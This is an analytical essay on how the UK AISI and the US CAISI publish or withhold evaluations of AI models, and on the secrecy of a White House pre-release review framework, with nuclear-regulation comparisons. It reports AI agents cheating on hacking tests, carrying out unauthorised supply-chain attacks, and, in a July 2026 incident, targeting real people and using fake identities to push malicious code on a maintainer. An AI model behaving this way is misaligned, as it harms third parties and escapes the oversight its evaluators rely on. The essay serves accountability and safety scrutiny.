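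In November 2024, *Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the institute had tested 16 models but could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. Six days later, AISI and its American counterpart, US AISI (now CAISI), published AISI's first full report on a named model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their tests, explained how they had measured uncertainty and disclosed that they had corrected a few bugs at the last stage. They had given Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on October 22, and they published the report four weeks after that release.

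The two institutes released a similar report on OpenAI's o1 in December, 13 days after the model came out. According to their summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), o1 solved 36% of AISI's hacking challenges at the "apprentice" level and the best older model solved 46%. In the full report, both solved 46%. One of the figures for o1 may be a mistake, or the institutes may have counted differently. Readers can ask about the difference because both documents are public.

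The British team withheld its biology findings from both reports, but the Americans published theirs, which came from a public set of questions. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its safety report on o1 but said they were "not included in this report".

For the next eleven months, no title or summary in AISI's list of posts named a model it had tested. In November 2025 it published tests of whether three Claude models behaved as intended, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The following month it went back to publishing results without naming the models. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI explained that it had tested more than 30 models but had "primarily shared" its results "within government channels and with AI companies". It wanted the public to have some of this information too.

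UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives combined results and, by design, does not compare particular models or developers. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Of two models released six months apart, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. AISI also reported that the strength of safeguards varied greatly between providers. It did not name the two models, so buyers cannot tell from the report which providers have stronger safeguards.

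### Naming models in 2026

In April 2026 AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within two weeks of the model's announcement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. One chart compared the model with eight older models by name. A few weeks later AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the institute's simulated attacks. The press could now compare rival companies, as The Decoder did in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

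AISI had been slower to publish a general estimate. In December 2025 it had told the public that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, but it did not publish that figure until May. Three months is quick for a scientific result, but during that time ministers' advisers had a more alarming figure than the public did.

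In July AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched a week earlier. Its weights, the files that let anyone run it, were due for release four days after the report. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model lagged well behind the best American models. The report names Kimi K3 and another Chinese model but refers to the others only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Earlier that month AISI had named Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in its own comparison of Chinese and American models, so it had no general objection to naming American models in such a comparison. Readers cannot tell who preferred to leave the names out of the joint report.

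AISI has also published findings that companies would not have chosen to publicize. In July it reported that every model in its hacking tests had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* highlighted GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the most likely to search the internet for solutions.

On September 28 AISI contradicted the impression OpenAI had given of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of its instructions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two organisations ran different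 tests, so both results may be right, but a body that wanted to please OpenAI could easily have left its findings unpublished.

### Models tested and models named

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and devoted reports to five by name: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models tested for misbehaviour. It had also named a few others for comparison, and it named more in 2026. AISI has no duty to keep a public register of its tests, so readers cannot tell how many it has not made public.

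Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that had let AISI test their most advanced models. Yet every American model named in the titles and summaries of AISI's posts up to late October 2026 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google may have objected to publication, AISI may have found nothing remarkable, or Google's models may have appeared only in the charts. None of these explanations would prove favouritism, but readers cannot tell from the list of posts which one is right.

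How much AISI discloses also varies by subject. Its 2026 reports that name models mostly concern hacking and misbehaviour. AISI also tests models' knowledge of biology and chemistry, and found that models had far surpassed people with PhDs on some questions, but it published those results as trends across unnamed models. There are security reasons for caution about biology, but they apply more strongly to the questions and answers than to a company's name beside a score.

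### AISI reports on itself

AISI had a failure of its own in July 2026, while testing seven models on a hacking exercise with internet access and some of the companies' safety filters turned off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. Some of the AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer, had targeted real people and organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

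AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3 and published its *Incident Report* (2026) later that summer. It had run the exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. AISI also published the number of runs for each of these two models, so readers can calculate that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). OpenAI's account referred to Anthropic only as "another lab".

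The institute blamed itself for setting up some of the tasks wrongly, which led the agents to believe there was no permitted solution. It also acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It promised to fix these problems and said it was arranging an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, though the two were still settling what the review would cover. In October AISI published an update on its security and a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

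This was more candid than many agencies would have been, and much faster than the NRC's written explanation of Davis-Besse. But silence would have been risky, because the maintainer had seen the malicious code, the software platform GitHub had removed what the agent left behind, and two companies knew that their models were involved. In the model of exposure given earlier, the incident already had a high chance of leaving a trace. By contrast, when AISI agrees to soften a sentence about an unreleased model, there may be no witnesses outside AISI and the company.

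### The five layers at AISI

| Layer | What AISI makes public | What it keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of review | Its general approach and the kinds of test it uses | Detailed methods and the plan it writes before each test |
| Contacts with the firm | The fact that it gave the developer its findings | Correspondence and any comments on drafts |
| Findings | Selected results, some with models' names | Other results, including most on biology and chemistry by named model |
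| Decision or advice | Its refusal to declare any model safe | Most of its advice to government and developers |
| Test materials | Its testing software, Inspect, and dozens of tests | Privately written questions and details of high-risk tasks |

AISI makes most decisions about what to publish and withhold itself, within any limits set by its agreements with developers. In May 2024 it said it was setting up an external panel to review future publications. Such a panel can improve reports that AISI has decided to publish, but readers would also need to know who can block publication.

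The lack of a fixed standard limits even AISI's best reports. The NRC publishes the thresholds for its colour ratings, so a reader can argue that a green finding should have been white. In October 2024 AISI was still working out which abilities should count as dangerous, and it hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would be unacceptable. The Mythos Preview report gives a precise score, three completed attacks in ten attempts, but no threshold at which AISI would have advised against release. Without one, it is hard to show that AISI was too lenient with a developer.

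AISI also has a reason unrelated to misuse for keeping test materials secret. If questions are public, developers may train a model on them, deliberately or not, and the model may then score well by remembering the answers. AISI therefore writes some tests itself. In the o1 exercise, 32 of its 47 hacking challenges were private. It has released enough for other researchers to use its methods, but they cannot repeat its private tests exactly.

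### Private evaluators and developers' own reports

A private evaluator has no government ministry backing it and no right to see a model before release. Its access depends on a contract with the developer, which can also govern what the evaluator publishes. Unless the terms are public, readers do not know whether the developer could have changed or blocked the report.

Some private evaluators nonetheless publish detailed results that name the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one of the company's hacking tests, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any of the hardest ones. METR had also examined GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder reported that cheating by the model had badly compromised that investigation. Reports like these let readers compare an evaluator's results with AISI's,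 but agreement among them would be weaker evidence if a developer could have stopped all of them.

Developers publish the longest reports, usually when a model comes out. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI disclosed the unwelcome finding that the model had reached "Critical", a level in the company's own risk rules, for hacking ability. But a developer chooses its own tests and decides which outside results to include, and OpenAI left the institutes' tests out of its report on o1. AISI can correct a flattering account, as it did with Astra, only if it can publish without the developer's permission.

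### Is this enough?

AISI's defenders can fairly point out that it has less power than almost any regulator. A company that disliked AISI's reports could withhold its next model, or provide it without letting AISI switch off the safeguards. AISI and ministers would then know less. The government said in 2024 that it planned to give AISI a legal basis, which Ilott and Leung called critical to its power and independence. Even without one, AISI has published its testing software, its own mistakes and some very unflattering results about the two companies whose cooperation it most needs. A captured body would seem to have had little reason to publish these.

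The weakness of this defence is that it relies on the reports AISI chose to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AISI had tested 30 models, softened its findings on three and published nothing about those three. A reader could check every named report, find each one fair and learn nothing about the favours. An accommodating tester could also delay a report until customers had made their choice, and outsiders would not notice the delay if they did not know about the test.

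Some alarming findings can help a developer. When AISI reports that a model is unusually good at hacking, it warns governments but also tells customers that the model is powerful. A finding of weak safeguards doesn't help the company in this way, and AISI left out names when it compared safeguards in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its reports on cheating and on Astra's simulated attacks are better evidence of its independence, because no developer would want them.

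AISI could make its reports easier to check by publishing, with the results, the plan it writes before each test. The plan records how AISI will score the test and what kind of statements it expects to make. With the sensitive questions removed, the plan would let readers see whether AISI had dropped a planned test or changed how it reported the scores. Readers would still know nothing about tests on which AISI published no report.

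## US government testing of AI models and the end of public reports

AISI was naming more models in its reports while its American counterpart, CAISI, disclosed less. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. By August the administration had also finished rules for reviewing new models before release, which it showed to selected companies but did not publish. CAISI still reports on Chinese models, but at the time of the reported instruction it had not published a report devoted to an American model for a year and a half.

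### Five developers and more than 40 evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since it was the US AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan.

Under these agreements CAISI tests models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. It did not list the evaluations in the announcement, or disclose whether a developer may ask for changes to a report or block it.

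By that date CAISI and its predecessor had published five full reports on particular models or groups of models. Even if all five are among the 40 evaluations, about seven in eight had no public report. CAISI could hardly have described some of the others without revealing a company's plans, but that reason no longer applies once the model is on sale.

The Commerce Department soon removed its page announcing the deal with the three developers. The link led first to an error message and then to CAISI's general website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which drew on a Reuters report. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. NIST, CAISI's parent body, had also posted the announcement, but in early December its list of the centre's news included agreements with a non-profit and the General Services Administration and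 omitted this one. The programme seems to have continued, so the removal shows only that somebody preferred not to publicise the deal.

Lutnick made CAISI the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. According to the centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job also includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and securing "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up. CAISI's conflict is milder because it licenses nobody, but an unflattering report on an American model would still hurt a company it is supposed to help.

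### Executive Order 14409 and the instruction to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. A few weeks earlier, the administration had withdrawn a previous version when technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and to agree on a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that joins the framework asks the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else. "Trusted partners" then get the model before its general release.

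An earlier draft had reportedly allowed the government 90 days. The final order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects the framework to be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

Under the order, the threshold at which a model is covered by review is secret. The order did not classify the framework, but it did not require anyone to publish it.

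A week later, on June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal described the order as a win for him and for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, while others in the administration thought it gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

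Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes it as covering reports on "the capabilities of leading AI models". If that is right, CAISI could have kept publishing reports on weaker models.

### What CAISI published before and after

The record of publications is a better guide than the press reports. It shows what CAISI and its predecessor released about particular models:

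| Date | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (with AISI) | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 (with AISI) | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Tested November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *June 9, 2026* | *Press reports the instruction to stop* | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
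| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | China |
| After August 14, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

The instruction therefore changed less than the headlines suggested. Every report CAISI has issued on particular models under its new name, whether before or after June 2026, has been about Chinese models. In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

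The first report after the instruction, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long and dated July 8. It gives the developer's market value as of July 17, so CAISI was still editing it at least nine days later, unless one of the dates is wrong. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) when it was released in June, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

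The same report names the leading American models and gives their scores. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI tested the three American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public could therefore still read about the leading models' hacking ability a month after officials reportedly stopped reports on them, because the scores were in an appendix to a report on a weaker Chinese model.

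The joint UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 two weeks later did not name the strongest American models and gave only their average result. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, they reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. The two reports also give slightly different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% in the first and 24% in the joint report, possibly because the test settings differed.

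Officials may have meant the instruction to cover only reports devoted to American models, or they may have approved exceptions one at a time. Either explanation would fit the record. CAISI has not stopped publishing altogether. Besides its reports on Chinese models, NIST's list includes new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

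The reports CAISI does publish give a lopsided picture of American models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, which is useful to a buyer choosing between them. But American models appear only as the stronger side of a comparison, and CAISI has not published an assessment of whether an American company's safeguards are good enough in themselves. After June, people who wanted a government's criticism of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra had to read the British reports.

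### Ninety minutes to comply

On June 12, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, sent Anthropic a directive without any public process and gave it 90 minutes to comply. In response, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, states that the bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had used for such a purpose before.

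The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, at first only for "trusted partners" whose names and selection criteria it did not publish. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request and without any public order, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

If the NRC sent a reactor operator an order like this, the order and the operator's reply would go into the plant's docket. Protect Democracy had to cite another company's lawsuit, a legal blog and news reports for the Anthropic directive. CAISI has published no report on either model, so outsiders cannot check whether a danger justified the suspension.

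The decision to lift the controls is just as hard to judge. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and there is no docket that would show whether the company offered anything in exchange for their removal. At Davis-Besse, the NRC dropped its shutdown order after FirstEnergy offered a list of measures, and investigators could later compare that list with the draft order and ask whether the measures were enough.

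### The framework that selected companies saw

The administration met the order's 60-day deadline, which fell on August 1. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but would not be released. The official added that the White House would not "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

The next day White House staff went through the document with selected companies. Nvidia had staff at the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the document. No one outside the process learned which trusted partners would get new models early, or whether those partners could include foreign governments. On September 10 CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

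The public knows about the framework's contents from people who talked to Axios after the White House briefed them. By their account, the framework covers closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but it defines neither term clearly. It excludes open-source models. During a review of up to 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs every access, and even the developer's employees face limits on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review.

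Sharing responsibility among several offices makes favours harder to trace. The NRC keeps one numbered file for each licensing case. But if four or five offices review an AI model and each keeps its own e-mails, an outsider who suspects a favour must first work out which office might have granted it.

Early access is also worth money, because a security company that gets a powerful hacking model weeks before its competitors do can find and fix flaws for its customers first. Whoever picks the trusted partners therefore gives some companies an advantage over others. Companies that aren't picked have no published criteria to appeal to and may not know they were considered.

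### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. The requests covered the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced by the White House in July through which AI companies and the government coordinate the repair of software flaws. For both, Protect Democracy requested the text or terms, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority. Its *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the organization was not seeking the classified benchmarks.

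The Cyber Director's office answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The science office wanted the request delivered another way. The other two did not acknowledge it within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite it. Such delays are common. Adam Marshall's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that many reporters no longer use the law for work with a deadline shorter than a book's.

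Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for an injunction to speed up the release. It wanted the records out before September 30, when the legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire unless Congress extended them. It also argued that new models were already passing through the framework, so a victory at the normal pace of litigation would reveal the rules only after officials had applied them to several releases. It compared this with the July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators had published detailed accounts within about six weeks, yet those evaluators could not find out whether the government's review tested for the same behaviour.

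By September 15 the two sides had narrowed the list to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority. On October 30 the Cyber Director's office, writing for all four bodies, told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September.

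With the refusal came an index. In FOIA cases the government lists each record that it withholds and the exemption it claims, so that a judge can test the claims. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the contents:

| Records | Pages | Description in the index | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 1, 3, 5 |
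| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 | 46 | E-mails and one letter to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3, 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and the government cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 protects companies' confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The government also claimed that it could not separate out any part of any record for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's use of these exemptions by November 6.

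The records remain secret, but the index shows that the government started clearing trusted partners by June 25. The finished framework is dated five weeks later, so the first choices cannot have followed the final rules. According to the index's justification, the trusted partners come from customer lists that the labs submitted in confidence, which means the developers propose at least some of the companies that get early access to their own models.

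The government identified only one document on the legal authority, the draft order. The draft dates from nine days before the president signed the final order and includes discussion between the Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no finished document described as setting out the legal basis, and nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

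Exemption 1 covers only classified material, so the claim under it is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. The official may have been wrong, somebody may have classified the framework afterwards, or only part of it may be classified. If only part is classified, the claim that nothing can be separated out for release is harder to defend, because the document is seven pages long and several companies have already discussed it with White House staff.

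### A small office closer to the White House

On November 8 the Associated Press reported on CAISI in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

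Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story does not identify the office. This is weaker evidence than a document would be, but informal arrangements produce few documents. A formal transfer would need an order or at least a memorandum, which someone could request. If a White House official asked by telephone for a finding to be delayed, readers of the published result could not tell whether CAISI had just been slow.

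The Associated Press also reported the argument for the arrangement, that a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money. CAISI does need a sponsor, given its budget and lack of a permanent director. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks he has commissioned from his science advisers.

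Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, runs the presidential task force on AI and promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the end of January 2027. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October 2026, while he was helping to run the task force, his agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and demanding documents about their recent security incidents.

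### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration has given legal grounds for withholding records but little explanation of why CAISI should stop reporting. According to the Journal, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Gizmodo quotes the White House as telling the newspaper that the president's AI agenda is "a whole-of-government effort". A more specific defence would be that a separate verdict from CAISI could have caused confusion while agencies were working out a common threshold for dangerous models, and that a pause of a few months would have avoided this. That defence became weaker once the framework was finished and reports on American models still did not appear.

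Critics disagree about whether the order is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, complained that it "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the supposedly voluntary framework is a licensing system in practice.

They agree much more about secrecy. In September Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Common Cause, which took the NRC to court over its budget meetings in the 1980s, also signed. The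 groups argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government, and that open discussion would help it keep its lead over China.

Senators had made a similar request in August. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" and requests an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators argued that clear rules would strengthen national security by giving companies and their customers more reason to build and use American models. That month, members of Congress also started asking why CAISI's reports on AI systems had stopped.

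### Signs of capture and signs of political control

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry, and that the industry caused the shift. The exclusion of open-source models from the framework is the best candidate for such a shift. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, met Lutnick and Trump in Washington in the last week of July, when the framework was completed. Nvidia's staff then attended the meetings about the framework. The exclusion needs a public explanation because a review before release seems most valuable for open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded the files.

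There is an innocent explanation for excluding open models. Their American developers compete with Chinese ones that would face no such delay, and officials may have decided for themselves that a review would only help the Chinese. Without an earlier draft of the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the exclusion was there before Huang's visit. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 favoured the developers, but no public document shows who asked for it.

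Other facts count against capture by the big AI companies. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the reported instruction, and has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money. Anthropic had two products suspended worldwide. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". An agency serving the industry's wishes would be unlikely to have treated a leading company this way.

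These facts suggest political control instead, as do the order to CAISI to stop publishing, the dismissal of its director within days and the informal reporting line. Political control can still benefit particular firms. If officials can suspend one company's models within 90 minutes and choose which customers get early access to another's, every developer has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Protect Democracy fears that officials could use this power to reward some companies and punish others. In Laffont and Tirole's model the firm pays the agency for its silence, but here the government could favour firms in return for political loyalty.

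Some of the evidence points to neither. CAISI's small budget would limit what it could publish under any administration, and FOIA replies are slow across the government. The classified benchmark has an obvious security purpose. Reporting only on Chinese models fits several explanations. It makes American companies look good and serves the government's rivalry with China, but it also reflects CAISI's ability to download open Chinese models and test them without anyone's consent.

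The 28 messages about trusted partners could help to separate these explanations. It would suggest deference to the developers if officials approved the labs' customer lists almost unchanged, and political favouritism if they removed companies for no security reason. FOIA's exemptions do not bind Congress, so a committee could subpoena the messages, though the White House might refuse by claiming executive privilege. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and lawmakers have already promised to investigate ties between the White House and the industry, according to a tracker described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

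## The security argument for keeping findings secret

The White House cited national security when it refused to release its framework for reviewing AI models, and it may have had good reason. But officials can also cite security to hide a favour, and outsiders who cannot read the papers will struggle to tell the difference. The NRC's history offers a way to test the security argument, because the agency has withheld papers on security grounds for decades and some of them later became public.

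### What publication could give away

The argument for secrecy is strongest for test materials. AISI keeps some of its questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Publishing a successful attack on a model's safeguards is riskier, because anyone can copy it. Some government tests may also depend on secret knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps to run the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that it would reveal by using them in a public test.

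Published findings can help an attacker even if the test questions stay secret. If a government reports that one model can break into a company's network and rival models cannot, foreign spies learn which developer to target. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. If the government reports that a product's safeguards fail to block dangerous requests about biology, criminals learn which product to use.

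Secrecy about contacts and decisions lets people speak frankly. A developer's security staff may be willing to describe an unfixed weakness only if they trust the tester to keep it secret. Officials who must decide within days whether a model is too dangerous to release need colleagues to share tentative guesses, which people do less freely if they expect their e-mails to be published.

There is even a case for hiding the rules of review. A developer that knew the exact score at which the government would step in could aim for a score just below it. A rival state that read the rules could see which dangers the government had missed.

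In spring 2026, Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos model only to about 50 companies and organisations, which used it to look for flaws in software. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the government believed that Mythos's ability to develop software attacks made it a national security risk, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies.

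Officials' statements from that period mostly explain why they wanted to test such models. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would give "a clear road map to everybody about how this is going to go", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). He compared the process with the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves, minus trade secrets. The same month, an official statement on CAISI's new agreements, quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), called "rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Neither statement explains how a published result would help an attacker.

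### How the NRC labels its secrets

The NRC's strictest label for unclassified papers is Safeguards Information, which covers details such as a plant's guard force, its alarms and its plans for repelling an attack. Congress created the category in 1980 and told the NRC to restrict no more than necessary, and to withhold information only if releasing it could reasonably be expected to make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Anyone who discloses Safeguards Information without permission can be fined or prosecuted. The NRC's staff guidance bars these papers from ADAMS altogether (NRC, 2024), so members of the public searching there will not find even a title.

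The next group down is looser, and the NRC calls it sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information. The guidance lists nine kinds, including security-related information, companies' proprietary information and "sensitive internal information". No single law sets a test for the whole group, and staff apply the labels themselves. Even for labeled information, the NRC needs one of the nine FOIA exemptions to refuse a request.

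The NRC relied heavily on its powers to withhold information after September 11, 2001. Fear of an attack on a nuclear plant was reasonable, since the hijackers' leader had considered one as a target. The agency took its whole website offline for a time and removed documents it thought might help terrorists. In August 2004 it stopped publishing the results of security inspections. That October it closed ADAMS, its online document library, to the public while it searched for sensitive papers, then reopened it in stages.

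### The uranium spill in Tennessee

Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors and converts weapons-grade uranium into fuel for commercial ones. In May 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors sent the NRC, which licenses the plant, a classified letter about documents it had found on the NRC's website. The office feared that documents harmless on their own could together weaken the plant's security.

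That August the NRC told its staff to mark all future correspondence with Nuclear Fuel Services and a similar plant in Virginia about Navy work as "Official Use Only". It also removed 1,740 documents from ADAMS. The staff paper that set out the policy carried the same label, so the public did not know the policy existed.

On March 6, 2006, a supervisor at Erwin saw yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway, according to *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News. About 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution had leaked into a sealed cabinet called a glove box and spilled onto the floor. Enough of this liquid collected in the wrong shape can start a chain reaction by itself. The NRC judged that this could have happened in the glove box or in a nearby elevator pit, and that at least one worker would then probably have received enough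 radiation to cause serious illness or death.

The spill did not cause a chain reaction. The NRC informed the state's radiation office, and its inspector spoke to the mayor of Erwin, but Congress and the public heard nothing for 13 months. In February 2007 the agency settled the case without a fine, through an order that made the company review its safety culture with outside experts. The order gave the public 20 days to request a hearing, but the NRC had stamped it "Official Use Only", so the public could not read it. Physics Today's *Secrecy shrouds accident at nuclear plant* credits one commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, with getting the plant named when the NRC described the spill in its annual report to Congress that April.

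Once the policy was known, hardly anyone defended it. In a closed meeting on May 30, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that nobody wanted to help terrorists, but that this was "entirely separate" from an event that could have killed a worker. Luis Reyes, the senior staff official whose office had overseen the policy, admitted that "the pendulum maybe swung too far". Seven weeks later, on July 19, NRC (2007) announced that it was releasing the order and a transcript of the meeting with some passages removed, and that it was offering a new chance to request a hearing.

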